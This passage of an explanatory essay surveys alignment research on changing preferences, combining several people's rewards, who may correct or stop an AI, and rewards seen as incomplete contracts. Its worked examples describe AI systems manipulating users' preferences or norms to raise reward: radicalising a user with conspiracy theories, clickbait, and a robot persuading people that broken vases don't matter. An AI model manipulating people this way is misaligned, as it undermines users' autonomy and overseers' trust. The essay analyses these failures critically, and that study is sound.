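The AI persuades the person if it is judged by the later preferences, but not if it is judged by the earlier ones. Neither standard is right in every case. The same numbers fit a case where A is junk food and B is a sport the person comes to love, and a case where A is evenings with friends and B is a gambling app. If designers always use the later preferences, the AI may change people in any way that leaves them satisfied afterwards. If they always use the earlier ones, the AI ignores personal growth, so someone who comes to prefer B after a year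 of thinking about it will still get A.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation as a dynamic reward MDP:

(S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ})

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, so the AI's actions can change both. Carroll and colleagues call such a model normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. Adding θ to the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because somebody still has to decide which θ to use to score each step.

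In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. Over three steps the total is 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that uses his initial preferences keeps him one, and draws him back if he happens to lose interest.

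Using a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An AI that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score an AI's behaviour. To see how they differ, suppose the AI helps the person in the first example for ten days. Persuasion takes one day, during which the person gets neither A nor B, and without it their preferences would never change. If each day is scored by the preferences the person has that day, providing A throughout is worth 10 × 10 = 100, and persuading first is worth 9 × 15 = 135.

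| Objective | What scores each day | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | That day's preferences | Persuades, then provides B | Rewards influence |
| Final | The last day's preferences | Persuades and provides B | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The first day's preferences | Provides A | Can lock people in |
| Natural shifts | The preferences they would have had without the AI | Provides A | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
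| Constrained real-time | That day's preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Provides A | Often leaves little the AI can do |
| Myopic | That day's preferences, ignoring the future | Provides A | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that designers consider correct | A or B, depending on the designers | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the AI as worse than inaction | Depends on what inaction means | Often only inaction passes |

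Under the final objective, the AI could just as well give a person B for nine days while they don't want it, then persuade them to want it on the tenth.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. Among the policies that pass its test, it selects one that no other passing policy can beat under some preferences without doing worse under others. If the person would get A every day without the AI, providing A is the only policy that passes. If they would get neither A nor B without it, providing B passes too, because the earlier preferences rate B no lower than getting nothing.

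The length of time also matters. Over H days, persuasion yields more reward under the real-time objective if 15(H − 1) > 10H, so when H > 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for people with two possible cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward is higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Planning less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately and erodes their trust later, so a myopic system chooses it.

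They conclude that each of the eight objectives either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. This is only partly reassuring, because a friend usually has much less power to change someone than an AI that talks to them every day.

Designers would like to count changes in preferences that come from reflection and ignore those that come from manipulation or fatigue. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) shows why this is hard even without manipulation. Some participants who made moral decisions over several sessions considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. An AI should probably follow their later decisions if they had worked out what mattered to them, but their earlier ones if they had stopped considering all the information. *Constructive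 Alignment* (2026) argues that if success only means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects their agency and one that shapes what they want can score equally well.

### Adding up several people's rewards

An AI that serves several people needs some way to combine what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the usual technical argument to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose every person satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and so does the AI. Suppose also that they all share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility must be a weighted sum:

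U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ann and Bo share a flat. Ann values a warm flat at 1 and a cool one at 0, and Bo does the reverse. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent between the two. Multiplying all of Bo's rewards by 10 doesn't change his preferences, but it makes the AI always keep the flat cool.

Under the noisily rational model, an AI's estimate of how strongly people feel depends on the β it assumes for each of them. If Ann chooses warm 73% of the time, Bo chooses cool 95% of the time and the AI assumes a β of 1 for both, it will infer that Bo cares roughly three times as much as Ann. Bo may instead care exactly as much as Ann but have a higher β, meaning that he makes fewer mistakes.

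*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied methods of combining expected-utility preferences are all plain sums that differ only in the unit they implicitly choose for utility. Using rankings alone avoids the need for a unit. But as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet three modest conditions at once: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options without regard to other options, and it lets no single person always get their way.

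RLHF usually pools the choices of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule violates the second condition. Suppose three raters rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z and two rank them in the order Y, Z, X. If each rater compares every pair, X wins 6 comparisons, Y wins 7 and Z wins 2, so the reward model scores Y highest. Without Z, which no rater ranks first, X would beat Y by three votes to two.

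*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes maximising total welfare within explicit limits on the harm to any person or group. This makes the choice of how to balance people's interests visible, but adding up their welfare still requires measuring it in a common unit.

People may also misrepresent what they want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues study a robot that watches several people work and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Suppose Ann values X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 0. The others are divided, so the robot will make Z if she works on X, but Y if she works on Y. If she makes h items and the robot makes r, the totals are:

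honest: 10h

misleading: 8h + 8r

Ann does better by being honest only if h is more than 4r. Fickinger and colleagues show that people reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. This result fits general-purpose AI poorly, because people want such a system to do most of the work.

### Who may correct the system?

A weighted sum also doesn't determine whose orders an AI should follow. A toddler's welfare matters as much as a parent's, but only the parent should be able to stop the car. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers, companies, operators and users may all have a claim on what an AI does. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone, including people with malicious aims.

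According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), when several people use an assistant designed for one person, it may follow the instruction of someone with less authority. Anthropic's constitution, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), tells Claude to support correction by its legitimate principals and gives particular weight to the company's official processes. If the people giving instructions aren't legitimate, Claude no longer has to support their corrections. An AI that follows this rule has to judge who is legitimate, and it could get that wrong.

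The law offers little guidance so far. *The Law of Stop* (2026) repeats Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents may end up like space junk unless a framework specifies "under what authority to turn them off". One sensible arrangement would let any of several authorised people stop a system but require them to agree before changing its objective. This rule has to be specified separately because adding up their rewards does not produce it.

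### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better ways of combining preferences would not solve the problem, because preferences are not what an AI should ultimately serve. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things. A rater who compares two replies is usually judging which is more helpful or truthful, and may have no personal use for either reply.

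They accept that a reward can work well for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against price. A general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending one is best. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others on their behalf. In the example with A and B, such an assistant might tell the person about B but wouldn't wear down their resistance to it.

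For society as a whole, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems that follow norms negotiated by the people they affect. They argue that a single system maximising everyone's preferences would face an intractable planning problem, concentrate enormous power and run against the incentives of every developer able to build it. Norms would also protect people whose preferences could be outweighed when everyone's are added together. Even if most users would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, copyright holders could have a veto.

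People may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who disagree can often use separate systems, and that a few minimum standards should be easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everybody's preferences. Their reply seems right for road rules but less convincing for systems whose effects nobody can opt out of. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that people with bad values may negotiate norms that endorse those values.

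Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to institutions. A user may want meaningful connection, which a platform measures as daily active users and its investors see as quarterly revenue. An AI that served the company perfectly would still fail the user. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and distinguish a lasting value from an addiction. It acknowledges these models are still mostly theoretical.

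### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Employers have a similar problem when they instruct workers. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything and some things are too hard to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more.

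Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid on the same terms would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because courts, customs and the worker's own sense of shame supply the missing term. The right action also depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, most people would accept a broken vase, but perhaps not if the vase were sacred.

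Agency law fills gaps in a similar way. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes rules under which an agent's authority covers what it reasonably understands its instructions to allow. The article gives the example of an AI that buys a plane ticket to Japan when someone asks it to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The law also assumes that the person giving instructions can revoke the agent's authority at any time.

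The comparison can help designers choose rewards. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, designers might reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed if they can't reliably reward it for being considerate to other drivers. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible reply to every possible prompt.

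Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI to learn what a community would consider wrong, because they consider writing the community's norms into it as impossible as writing a complete contract. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn this way. A group of models answered difficult questions together while following an arbitrary norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and withheld its reasoning from a newcomer that broke the norm. Newcomers that could only remember earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model.

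Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, but results varied widely with the type of norm. The newcomers also copied habits that the group didn't enforce, and kept doing so when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. The test suggests that models may struggle with the unwritten rules of a particular workplace. It doesn't show that a model would misjudge the vase, because the norms were deliberately absent from the models' training data.

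### Norms still have to guide choices

Defenders of the standard formulation can reply that a norm affects what an AI does only if it changes how the AI ranks its options, and a reward can do that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves suggest giving negative weight to actions that a community would punish. For example:

reward = task reward − 5 × P(people would consider the action wrong)

Suppose going round the vase lowers the task reward by 0.2, and there is a 90% chance that people would consider breaking it wrong. Breaking it incurs a penalty of 4.5, so the robot goes round. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the delay might lower the task reward by 3, and the chance of disapproval might fall to 5%. The penalty is now 0.25, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

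Designers could instead use a constraint that forbids any action people would probably consider wrong. Unlike a penalty, a constraint applies no matter how valuable the task is. If breaking the vase let the robot deliver five more boxes worth 1 each, the robot would break it despite the penalty of 4.5, but a constraint would prevent this.

This reply is correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer most of the objection, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the numbers should represent and who gets to decide them. They even suggest that existing methods, including RLHF, could train assistants to meet the standards they propose.

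Norms also change, and an AI can influence them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that current training methods fix their standard when developers collect the data, so a model keeps following that standard even after norms change. Updating the standard continuously would avoid this, but it would give the robot another way to raise its reward. If the robot could reduce the chance of disapproval from 90% to 3% by convincing people that vases don't matter, the penalty would fall to 0.15 and the robot would no longer benefit from going round the vase. Designers could add a norm against manipulation, but they would then have to specify which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.
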